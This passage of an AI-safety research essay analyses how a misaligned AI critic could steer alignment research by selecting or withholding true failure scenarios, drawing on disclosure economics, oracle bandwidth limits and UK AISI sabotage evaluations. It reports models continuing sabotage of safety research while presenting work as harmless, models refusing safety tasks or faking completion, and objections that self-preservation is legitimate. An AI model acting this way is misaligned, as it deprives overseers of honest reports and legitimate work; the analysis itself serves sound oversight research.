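Haghtalab and colleagues also compare a well-informed expert whose preference differs from the receiver's with an ally who shares the receiver's preference but has fewer signals. Which of them helps the receiver more depends on how often the noise produces extreme values.

With normal noise, extreme values are rare, and the largest of many signals is fairly predictable. Its variance shrinks slowly towards zero as the number of signals grows. The receiver can therefore correct for the expert's bias quite accurately, which makes an expert with enough signals better than any given ally, however large the gap.

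With Laplace noise, which has fatter tails, this no longer works. For a scale of 1, the variance of the largest signal levels off at π²/6, or about 1.64, as the expert gets more signals. An ally who shows whichever of two signals is closer to the state gives a variance of only 0.5, and one with ten signals gives 0.02. Once the gap is large enough, the receiver should prefer an ally with two signals to an expert with a million.

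Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, also found that the effect of selection depends on the shape of the noise. In their model, an evaluator tests a simple hypothesis with a sample that someone else may have selected. Selection that the evaluator anticipates can make the sample more informative, as it does when the noise is normally distributed. So if the team knows how a critic selects evidence, that critic is not always worse than a source that picks evidence at random.

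Failure scenarios probably have fat tails, in that a large set of possible stories about advanced AI will include some very strange ones. The number of strange stories is weak evidence about the proposal they concern. Nobody has measured such a distribution, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a team should not assume a more capable critic is more useful just because it finds more scenarios.

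### A team that does not know the critic's aims

The receiver is right on average only if he knows Δ and n, because he needs both to subtract the right amount. A team with a possibly misaligned critic knows neither the critic's goals nor how many scenarios it found.

In the earlier uniform case, with a gap of 0.1 and 100 signals, a team that takes the critic to be honest subtracts nothing. A critic that expects this trust shows a signal about 0.1 above θ, which is easy to find among 100, and gets the action it wants. Because this signal isn't extreme, a team that watches for exotic or one-sided scenarios would miss it, though it might catch a critic that expects suspicion. Suspecting an honest critic also leads to error. If the critic shows a signal close to θ and the team subtracts 0.98, the team's action is almost a full unit too low.

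A mistake about n also biases the team's action. Suppose the team knows the gap is 1 but believes the critic has found only three signals. With a gap this large, the critic shows its largest signal. The largest of three is 0.5 above θ on average, so the team subtracts 0.5. If the critic found 100, its largest signal is about 0.98 above θ on average, and the team's action is about 0.48 too high. An AI system can search through far more scenarios than a human colleague, so a team that judges it by experience with colleagues may well make this mistake.

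Some other assumptions also fail. The sender must show one signal, but a critic may show several or none. The receiver knows the noise distribution, but failure scenarios don't even have a common scale. The sender also has a reason to be informative, because she wants the action to follow the state, while a misaligned critic might not care about the quality of the research at all. Haghtalab and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier model by the economist Paul Milgrom, in which a seller who may reveal a fixed number of facts about a product always reveals the most favorable ones.

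The model therefore supports the steering argument more strongly than its main results might suggest. The reassuring result, that selection reduces precision without shifting the average, is the one that requires the most knowledge about the sender. A team without that knowledge could face both a loss of precision and a shifted average.

### How people respond to selected evidence

The receivers in these models also reason perfectly, but people may not. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which senders tried to influence receivers by selecting verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection distorted communication more than concealment did. This supports the concern that true scenarios can mislead, though the senders were people with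 simple incentives and the evidence was much easier to interpret than an argument about alignment.

Another experiment, in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, compared senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Those with two disclosed more unfavorable information, expecting receivers to become suspicious about anything left out, particularly if only one of the two was disclosed. The receivers did not become more suspicious, because they missed the strategic connection between a sender's decisions about the two attributes. A team that receives a detailed criticism of A and hears little about B needs to make a similar connection.

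*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that comes closer to the critic's setting, because participants judged a research paper with the help of an AI critique. The machine learning conference ICLR had rejected the paper they judged in 2025, after its four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 is a clear rejection, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a clear acceptance.

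ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique of the anonymous manuscript without giving a rating. Wang and colleagues then gave the critique to four new people, whom they called supervisors: two AI security researchers, a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student. Each worked alone and could look at the manuscript, though only two did. They rated the manuscript 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell from 5.75 to 5.25, and the standard deviation from about 2.1 to 0.5.

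Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation. The critique listed many strengths and weaknesses, which may have drawn everyone towards the middle of the scale. They warn that a detailed critique can shape people's judgments by which issues it selects and how it presents them, but that a shorter one might leave out useful evidence.

The agreement has other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues had picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without a shared critique. The original reviewers also gave their ratings after the authors had replied to them, while the new supervisors saw no such exchange. No comparison group rated the paper without the critique or with a different one. The study therefore can't show that the critique caused the agreement, let alone that a differently slanted critique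 would have moved the ratings up or down.

Another result complicates the anchoring explanation. When ChatGPT rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and found no problems with the critique. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model may favor its own work. Whatever the reason, the critique did not make a rating near the borderline inevitable, so the people who read it must have added their own judgment of how much each weakness mattered.

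That judgment matters for steering. Wang and colleagues separate whether a criticism has good evidence from whether it justifies its influence on a decision, which they call "decision proportionality". The repairable flaw a1 would pass a check of the evidence, but it would not justify giving up A. A team that checks only whether scenarios are true would never consider whether they justify their influence on the decision.

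Wang and colleagues used one paper, four supervisors and a critic that nobody had reason to think misaligned, so they can show only that such a process is workable and that a shared critique might make people's judgments more alike. All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved the quality of their work, while the fourth thought it lowered the quality and worried that the critique might be biased. If shared critiques do make judgments more alike, adding more people to a team would help less than it seems. Averaging four people's ratings halves the typical error when their errors are independent and equal in size, but an error they all take from the same critique remains in the average at full size.

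## Withholding real failure scenarios

In the example of proposals A and B, the misaligned critic left out b1, the fatal flaw in B. An honest critic that missed b1 would have told the team just as little about B.

### Why a critic may report nothing

A critic withholds a failure scenario when it finds a real failure that the rules allow it to report but doesn't report it. An omission matters only if an honest critic would have reported the failure. For example, leaving out a trivial fault to keep an answer short does not harm the team.

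Suppose the team asks what is wrong with B and the critic answers that it found no failure. It may have missed b1, perhaps because it never worked out what the model would learn during training. It may have recognised that something was wrong but been unable to describe a case where B fails, even if it could rank B below a sound proposal every time. A rule may have barred it from reporting b1, as R1 would by permitting only scenarios about sensor tampering. Or it may have found b1, been allowed to report it, and left it out.

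A refusal differs from withholding because the team can see it. If a critic declines to examine B, the team knows B is still unchecked, unless the team's software records the refusal as an empty list of failures.

A longer search or a better critic helps with missed flaws, and training in explanation may help with flaws the critic can't describe. None of these helps much when the critic withholds flaws it has found, and a more capable critic may find more flaws worth hiding.

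It is also unclear what it means for an AI system to have "found" a flaw. Researchers usually infer this from the model's behaviour, such as a consistent preference for the sounder of two answers, or from its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). Both kinds of evidence can point to a flaw that the model never mentions, without showing why the model didn't mention it.

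### What "no failure found" is worth

Let p be the probability, before the team asks, that a proposal has a flaw. Let r be the probability that an honest critic would report the flaw if it exists, and m the probability that the critic withholds what it finds. Assume the critic never reports a false flaw.

If the flaw exists, the critic reports it with probability (1 − m)r, so it stays silent with probability 1 − (1 − m)r. If there is no flaw, the critic is always silent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a flaw after silence:

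P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − (1 − m)r) / [p(1 − (1 − m)r) + 1 − p]

With r = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of a flaw before asking | m = 0 | m = 0.3 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 9% | 27% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 77% | 90% |

If a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, an honest critic's silence lowers that chance to 9%. If the critic has a 30% chance of withholding a flaw, the chance that remains after silence is three times as high, and if it always withholds, the team learns nothing from its silence. If most proposals have a flaw, as ARC's contest suggests for hard problems, even an honest critic's silence leaves the chance of a flaw close to 50%.

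The formula depends on m and r only through the product (1 − m)r, so a critic that would find every flaw but has a 10% chance of withholding gives the same assurance as an honest critic that finds 90% of them. The chance of withholding limits what the team can gain from a more capable critic. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.3, raising r from 0.9 to 1 reduces the chance of a flaw only from 27% to 23%. The team needs evidence about the critic's aims to reduce it much further.

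An average value of m can also mislead, because a misaligned critic has no reason to hide flaws in proposals it wants the team to abandon. If it hides flaws in only one proposal out of ten, its average m is 0.1, but m is 1 for that proposal, and the critic's silence is no evidence that the proposal is sound. Asking the critic again may uncover flaws it missed by chance, but not ones it consistently withholds.

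The value of r also varies widely between systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, with 357 planted errors. Given the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 detected 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. If p = 0.5 and the critic is certainly honest, silence at those rates would leave a 28%, 39% or 47% chance of a flaw, respectively. The highest rate on either set of papers was 81.1%, for GPT-5.5 with long instructions on the machine learning papers, which would leave a 16% chance.

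The rate also depended on the kind of error. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 22% of the misrepresented citations. If it flagged no errors, that would therefore be much better evidence that the numbers were consistent than that the citations were accurate.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted specific errors that a reviewer could locate in the text, and didn't test judgements about a paper's significance. A flaw like b1, which depends on what a future system would learn, is probably harder to find, so r for conceptual criticism may be lower than these figures. False reports matter less, because if an honest critic wrongly reported a flaw in 10% of sound proposals, the 9% in the table would become 10%.

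### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have asked whether a sender who can stay silent but cannot lie gains anything by staying silent. The key result, which they call "unravelling", is that a sender who wants to make a good impression always ends up disclosing their evidence if the observer knows they have it. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) traces this result to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

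Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the seller knows the value and can prove it. The buyer considers each value equally likely and would at first expect a silent seller's product to have a quality of 2.5 on average. Sellers with a 3 or a 4 do better by disclosing. A silent seller must then have a 1 or a 2, so the buyer expects 1.5, and sellers with a 2 disclose as well. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosure, so the buyer correctly infers from silence that the quality is 1.

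If this reasoning applied to the critic, the team wouldn't need to force it to speak. If the critic said nothing about B, the team would assume the worst.

The reasoning fails when the observer is unsure whether the sender has any evidence. Haghtalab and colleagues credit this exception to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a project is worth 0 or 6 with equal probability, and the sender can prove its value only if evidence arrives. If evidence always arrives, the observer can infer from silence that the project is worth 0. If evidence arrives half the time, there is a quarter chance that the sender has proof of a 6 and discloses it, and a quarter chance that the sender has proof of a 0 and hides it. The other half of the time, the sender has no proof, and the project is worth 3 on average. The observer's best estimate after silence is (½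 × 3 + ¼ × 0) / ¾ = 2. A sender with proof of a 0 gains by staying silent because the observer can't distinguish that sender from one with no proof.

A team faces this uncertainty with any critic, since even an excellent one sometimes finds nothing. A restriction can add to the uncertainty by giving the critic another excuse for reporting nothing.

Unravelling is also harder with failure scenarios because it starts with the sender who has the best news and can prove it. For a critic that favors B, the best news would be that B has no flaw, and no failure scenario can prove that. The team therefore has no reason to expect a critic with good news to come forward, and can't infer bad news from silence. But a critic could prove some narrow claims, such as that a fully specified toy system never enters a certain state. If such a proof should be easy to produce and the critic doesn't offer one,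 the team has some reason to worry.

The ability to hide bad results can also affect which project people choose. Ben-Porath and colleagues let the sender choose between the risky project and a safe one that is always worth 4. The observer doesn't see the choice. If the observer expects the safe project, they estimate 4 when the sender stays silent. The sender can then secretly switch to the risky project, disclose a 6 if possible, and otherwise stay silent and still get 4. So the observer can't keep expecting the safe project. When evidence arrives at most half the time, the sender chooses the risky project in the only equilibrium. That project is worth 3 on average, so the sender would have been better off with no control over disclosure.

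People write the proposals in ARC's game, but a critic that steers their choice could have a similar effect. The critic's best strategy would be to favor proposals whose failures are easy to hide. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that the problem disappears if a challenger who wants to expose bad news is exactly as likely as the sender to have evidence. A second critic could serve as that challenger only if it were about as good as the first at finding flaws and had no reason to hide the same ones.

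### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh, Leike and other OpenAI researchers measured the gap between a language model's ability to recognise flaws and its ability to state them. They trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and describe the flaws, and found that the models' critiques helped people find more flaws. Each model learned all the tasks together, so in principle it should have been able to describe in a critique any flaw it could recognise when judging an answer.

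To compare the abilities, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's judgement of which answer was less likely to have flaws. In the second, the model critiqued the answers and people decided which critique described the more serious problem. If the first method led to better choices, the model must have used information that its critiques didn't convey.

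This happened when the answers were summaries or solutions to a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and a reading comprehension test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models grew, which suggested that larger models still had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

Such a gap doesn't prove that a model has identified a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise the style of someone who tends to write poor summaries, and mark a summary down without finding a flaw in it. They also acknowledge that their approach doesn't address problems a model cannot put into words, which may be central to alignment.

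*Inside-Out* (2025), a later study of factual questions, compared rankings of possible answers based on a model's internal state with rankings based on its outputs. The internal method revealed more knowledge in all three language models studied, with an average relative gap of 40%.

Another approach is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts to it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, put wrong intermediate answers into arithmetic problems and gave them to small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish corrupted problems from clean ones. It scored above 0.98 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked the models how confident they were, the models gave only two values and were wrong about equally often at both.

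These models' activations contained a signal that the problem was corrupted, but the models didn't reliably use it in either their stated confidence or their calculations. The probe was also close to chance at predicting whether a model would give a wrong final answer. It would therefore be too strong to say that the models knew about the errors and kept quiet.

Models sometimes use information about an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning ended with the wrong result. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted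 on new problems that the models could not have memorised.

A team that hopes to catch withholding by reading the critic's reasoning could therefore miss it, because the critic may have detected b1 even if its reasoning never mentions b1. The experiment gives only limited support for this worry. Arithmetic is much simpler than criticism of a research proposal, and silent corrections fell to at most 1.9% of cases when Phan and colleagues did not alter the models' reasoning.

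The closest evidence about research proposals comes from *Tampered ML*, by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026). They took experiments from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, producing 1,858 pairs. A model had to pick the sounder design in each pair, once with the original first and once with the flawed version first. The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders for about 78% to 79% of pairs.

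Models that chose the flawed design had often named the flaw but dismissed it as standard practice, accepted the design's own justification, or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. Sometimes a model chose correctly when the designs were presented in one order but preferred the flawed design when the order changed. Among the more capable models, the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of these cases.

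On a set of 896 hard pairs, two models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design had a flaw, and better again when they named the type of flaw. Scoring each proposal separately is closer to a critic's job than comparing two, and when models did this, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. The best model reached only 68.8%. Some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, because human reviewers' verdicts imply that only about 86% of the pairs are valid.

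If a critic mentions b1 only after a hint that B had a training problem, that is weak evidence of withholding, because hints also improved the answers of these models, which had no apparent reason to protect the flawed designs. For the same reason, a critic caught withholding b1 could plausibly claim that it had needed the hint.

The team may not notice the gap by itself. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and AI models looked for errors in flawed chains of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest type to detect. Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions because the reader has to think of what should have been there. When prompted to look for omissions, the models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A second AI that checks a critic's report for missing failures could have the same trouble.

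### Tests for sabotage of safety research

None of these experiments gave a model a motive to hide a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, came closer to studying motive in two 2026 reports on whether models would sabotage safety research.

In the earlier report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another AI played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant's tasks included generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing a system for monitoring other models. Some tasks had ordinary aims, such as improving mathematical performance. Others might conflict with the assistant's own preferences,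 such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers used five sets of scenarios, and in some of them the research would change the assistant itself.

An AI grader flagged a small number of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a subset and judged all of them false alarms, mostly because the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage, but thought the models had probably misunderstood the task.

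Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined safety-related tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 declined them far less often. The refusals depended mainly on the goal of the research. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 sometimes objected that self-preservation can be legitimate, or that they shouldn't help to train themselves. When they worked without a user, they often called the task-completion tool without attempting the task. An automated review system could easily record this as a finished review that found no problems.

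Visible refusals can still distort research if they fall mostly on one kind of proposal, because those proposals get less criticism. Refusals can also change a critic's measured accuracy. Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*. Ebadian and colleagues found that its accuracy was 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but 73.5% when they counted each refusal as an error.

UK AISI's later report, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers 297 scenarios and four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In the unprompted test, where the models carried out a whole task on their own, the researchers found no sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Even if the scenarios were independent trials, finding no sabotage in 297 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

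In a second test, each model took over a task in which an earlier AI had already begun to sabotage the research, and could either correct the problem or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 0%. This situation is artificial, though it could arise if several models worked on one project. UK AISI leaves open whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

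One result from this test is close to withholding. In 65% of the runs where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model reasoned privately about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers don't know what caused the difference. The result does show that a current model can keep relevant information out of its report when its context already points toward sabotage, and that its reasoning can sometimes reveal this.

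The institute's researchers say the test scenarios cover only some kinds of research. They also found that all the models in the later report could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so the models may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

The absence of unprompted sabotage is not enough reason to set m close to zero, because the institute tested agents that carry out research tasks, and m concerns silence about flaws in a written proposal. The graders in the earlier report knew what good and bad performance would look like in each scenario, and they could compare that with a record of the agent's actions. To recognise withholding, a grader would have to know that the proposal has a flaw and that the critic found it, and a team asking a critic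 about a new proposal knows neither. If only the critic has found b1, it can also be fairly confident that nobody will catch it staying silent, and Souly and colleagues thought their tests might miss sabotage by a model with that confidence.

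## How to measure a critic's influence on research

A team that can't tell whether its critic is misaligned can still estimate how much damage a misaligned one could do. It could count the messages the critic can send, or compare the research produced with an honest critic, a misaligned critic and no critic. Counting messages is much easier, but two restrictions can allow the same number of messages even when only one of them prevents any damage.

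### Counting possible answers

If a critic must choose one of N answers, its choice conveys at most log₂ N bits. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight answers at most 3. This limit holds regardless of the critic's goals or capabilities.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke based their low-bandwidth oracle on this limit. The oracle picks its answer from a short list and gets its reward by the end of the episode. They claim that even a superintelligent oracle of this kind would not manipulate its users into releasing it and would still have an incentive to give useful answers. The claim assumes that every answer on the list is safe to read and that the oracle optimizes only for its reward in the current episode. A critic with preferences about which proposal the team adopts breaks the second assumption. Their argument about the oracle's incentives would therefore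 not apply to such a critic, although the limit of log₂ N bits still would.

In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) names two joint winners for low-bandwidth oracles, one of whom proposed using the oracle to criticize alignment plans. In this proposal, a team lists possible lines of criticism and the oracle picks one. The team picks another at random, spends equal time on both, and rewards the oracle if its choice proves more useful.

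The reward is only as accurate as the team's judgment of what was useful. In a similar entry, the oracle picks the paragraph of a proposal most worth studying. Its author admitted that this setup would reward apparent insight instead of actual insight. A commenter agreed that this would remain a problem until people can measure actual insight.

### How bits add up over many questions

A team would probably ask its critic more than one question. With 20 questions and eight possible answers to each, there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible sequences of answers, so the critic can convey up to 60 bits. That is far too many sequences for anyone to check in advance. If the critic may also refuse to answer, it has nine options per question, and the maximum rises to about 63 bits.

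Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that answers may be safe separately but dangerous together. In their example, people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This causes no problem if they can check each half before going on, but if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The best questions for such oracles are therefore ones that people can split into parts and verify one at a time.

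Criticism of proposals only partly meets this condition. The team can check each failure scenario when it arrives, but can't check until much later, if at all, whether 20 true scenarios have moved the team towards a worse proposal.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also lists resetting the oracle after each question as a safeguard, so that it can't manipulate people over a series of answers. A reset would make it harder for the critic to follow a plan that depends on its earlier answers. But a critic that favors proposal B over proposal A doesn't need memory to object to A in every session, and the team will remember all of its objections.

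### Why a few bits can decide a choice

The length of a critic's answer in bits indicates little about what depends on it. A critic could use 60 bits to point out trivial faults in a proposal the team was already going to reject. It could also answer "no failure found" when the team asks about proposal B, and that single bit could decide which proposal the team adopts. One participant in Armstrong's contest described a more extreme case, in which a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the options on an oracle's list would stop it. If the oracle expects more reward under the hostile AI, it can let that AI arise just by recommending a different option.

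The number of bits in the critic's answer limits how likely the critic can make a bad outcome. Suppose the outcome would have probability p if the team received one of N possible answers at random. Since p is the average of the outcome's probability over all N answers, no single answer can make the outcome more likely than N × p. If a random answer would lead to a disaster one time in a billion, a critic choosing among eight answers (three bits) can raise the chance to at most eight in a billion. With 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of answers, N × p is greater than 1, so the limit gives no protection.

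A bandwidth limit also gives little protection when the bad outcome is already fairly likely. If the team would adopt B 40% of the time after a random answer, multiplying that chance by 2.5 makes it certain, which takes only 1.3 bits. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better at preventing unlikely disasters, such as an answer that persuades people to release the AI, than at preventing an ordinary wrong choice between two plausible proposals.

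### Keeping answers close to a default distribution

One of the comments on Armstrong's contest suggested limiting how far an oracle may depart from a default distribution, instead of limiting the number of answers. Let P₀(x) be the default probability of answer x. The oracle must prove to a simple, trusted program that it gives each answer with a probability P(x) that satisfies

P(x) ≤ c × P₀(x)

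for some constant c. The program then draws the answer at random from the oracle's distribution. If harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under the default and c is 8, the oracle can raise this to at most 1 in 125. Each doubling of c gives the oracle another bit of influence. Even at c = 1 it has one bit, because it can decide whether the team gets an answer at all. The commenter warned that it would be disastrous to keep raising c until the oracle answers if the oracle can cooperate with itself across episodes, since it could refuse each time in order to get more freedom.

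The proposal is closely related to quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better part of a trusted distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring option. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. The apple is probably fine, although nobody has inspected it. But the paper also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. It warns that accepting more risk may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

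For a critic, the default could come from human reviewers' reports. Suppose reviewers report no failure half the time and would mention b1, the fatal flaw in B, once in 10,000 reports. With c = 2, a misaligned critic can answer "no failure found" every time. Even with c = 8, an honest critic can report b1 at most once in 1,250 answers. The rule would therefore let a misaligned critic withhold every flaw and would block almost all reports of the kind of flaw that people miss.

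Another entry used differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to a database's answers so that no single record affects them much. Suppose a team collects 100 messages and fears that a hostile AI wrote ten of them. If changing one message can change the probability of any result by at most about 1%, changing all ten can change it by at most about 10%. This could work for a rough count of messages that mention training failures, but it would not let anyone read an argument. The entry's author conceded that adding this much noise to the messages themselves would scramble them completely. Another participant pointed out that the approach seemed to rule out many of the most desirable uses.

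Developers of language models often instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(P(x)/P₀(x)) over the answers the system gives. This is a weaker safeguard because the system can stay close to the default most of the time and depart from it sharply on occasion. Half a bit of KL divergence is nearly enough to raise the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. With a limit of half a bit on each answer, c = 1.41 and the chance stays below 1 in 700. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that people should expect policies that score well on a proxy and badly on the real goal even when their KL divergence from a trusted policy is moderate.

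The divergence needed to reverse a recommendation also depends on how one-sided the default was. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) shows that, for a choice between two options, the required divergence rises sharply as the default probability of the favored option approaches 1. If the default recommends A 99% of the time, making A and B equally likely takes about 2.3 bits. At 90% it takes 0.74 bits, and at 60% only 0.03. A team is most likely to want a critic's advice when a decision is close, and a very small divergence is then enough to change the result.

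### Comparing outcomes

The alternative is to measure what happens to the research. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) considers a general version of this, comparing the probabilities of possible worlds if an AI is switched on with their probabilities if it isn't. KL divergence can't be used for this comparison because it is infinite when the AI's own existence is certain in one case and impossible in the other. Other measures stay finite, but any measure of change would count an honest critic's help as impact, so a team that wants good research needs to measure the value of the outcome.

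A measure of influence also needs a baseline, and an obvious one is having no adviser. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, use this baseline in a model where a person guesses a string of bits. An AI that sees the bits tries to get the person to guess 1 as often as possible. They prove that when the AI uses a strategy that is best for itself, the person's expected number of correct guesses is at most 3/2 of what it would be with no AI. They also give a six-bit example in which the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the best possible general bound is between 39/31 and 3/2.

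If the bits are independent, the AI's advice adds nothing to the person's score. Suppose there is a single bit, which is 1 with probability 0.3. Without advice, a person guesses 0 and is right 70% of the time. The AI can say "1" whenever the bit is 1 and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is 0. It then says "1" 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, which is just enough for the person to follow it. When it says "0", it is always right. The person is still correct in 30% + 40% = 70% of cases, but now guesses 1 60% of the time instead of never.

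The person in this model knows the AI's aims and strategy and can ignore its advice, so the advice never lowers their expected score. A team that mistakes a misaligned critic for an honest one lacks this protection and could do worse than it would have without the critic.

### The outcomes for proposals A and B

Suppose proposal A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, and the team chooses A with probability 0.6 when it has no useful criticism. Without a critic, the expected value of its research is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The table compares this with the expected value when the team has a critic under no restriction, under R1 (only scenarios about sensor tampering) and under R2 (only scenarios with at least a 1 in 100 chance of happening).

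| Rule | Honest critic | Misaligned critic | Gap between them | Misaligned critic compared with no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| R1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| R2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With no restriction, both critics behave as they did in the original example, so the team ends up with A if the critic is honest and with B if it is misaligned.

R1 forbids any mention of b1. The honest critic can still describe a1 and its repair, but this gives the team no reason to think worse of B, so the value stays at 6. The misaligned critic reports a1 as before, and the team still ends up with B.

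R2 forbids a1, the misaligned critic's only means of turning the team against A. The honest critic can still report b1 and bring the value to 10. The misaligned critic says nothing, so the team chooses as it would have without a critic.

R1 shrinks the gap between the two critics from 10 to 6, but only by making the honest critic less useful. The misaligned critic does as much harm as before, so R1 looks like an improvement only if we judge it by the gap alone. R2 removes that harm, measured against having no critic. The remaining gap of 4 comes from the misaligned critic withholding b1, which an honest critic would have told the team about.

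Counting bits would not distinguish R1 from R2. If a1 and b1 are the only scenarios, an unrestricted critic has four possible answers, or 2 bits, because it can report neither, only a1, only b1, or both. R1 and R2 each leave two possible answers, or 1 bit.

The table also shows when the critic is worth consulting. If it is misaligned with probability m, the expected value is 10(1 − m) with no restriction, 6(1 − m) under R1 and 10 − 4m under R2. Compared with having no critic, an unrestricted critic is better only if m is below 0.4, a critic under R1 is never better, and a critic under R2 is never worse.

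R2's result assumes that the team's choice doesn't change when the critic reports no failure in either proposal. If the team asks only about B and is reassured by the answer "no failure found", its chance of choosing A might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The value would then be 4, and the misaligned critic would again be worse than none. R2 also works this well only because the harmful report falls below its threshold and the helpful one passes. This example doesn't show whether a threshold can guarantee anything in general.

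### Giving up some benefit to limit the harm

Restrictions that limit a misaligned system often make an aligned one less useful too. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this trade-off for a medical decision. A designer knows what share of patients need a treatment and chooses which further patient attributes to reveal to an AI. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one may lie as long as its report agrees with what the designer already knows.

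Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for a value of 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This report is consistent with the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, for a value of −0.6.

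If the attribute instead separates just under 20% of the patients from the rest, the AI can no longer make the larger group look worth treating. The best case falls to about 0.2 and the worst case improves to about −0.2. If the designer reveals nothing, both are 0. A designer who thinks the probability that the AI is misaligned is below 1/3 should choose the 40% split. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the split just under 20% is best, and above 1/2 the designer should reveal nothing.

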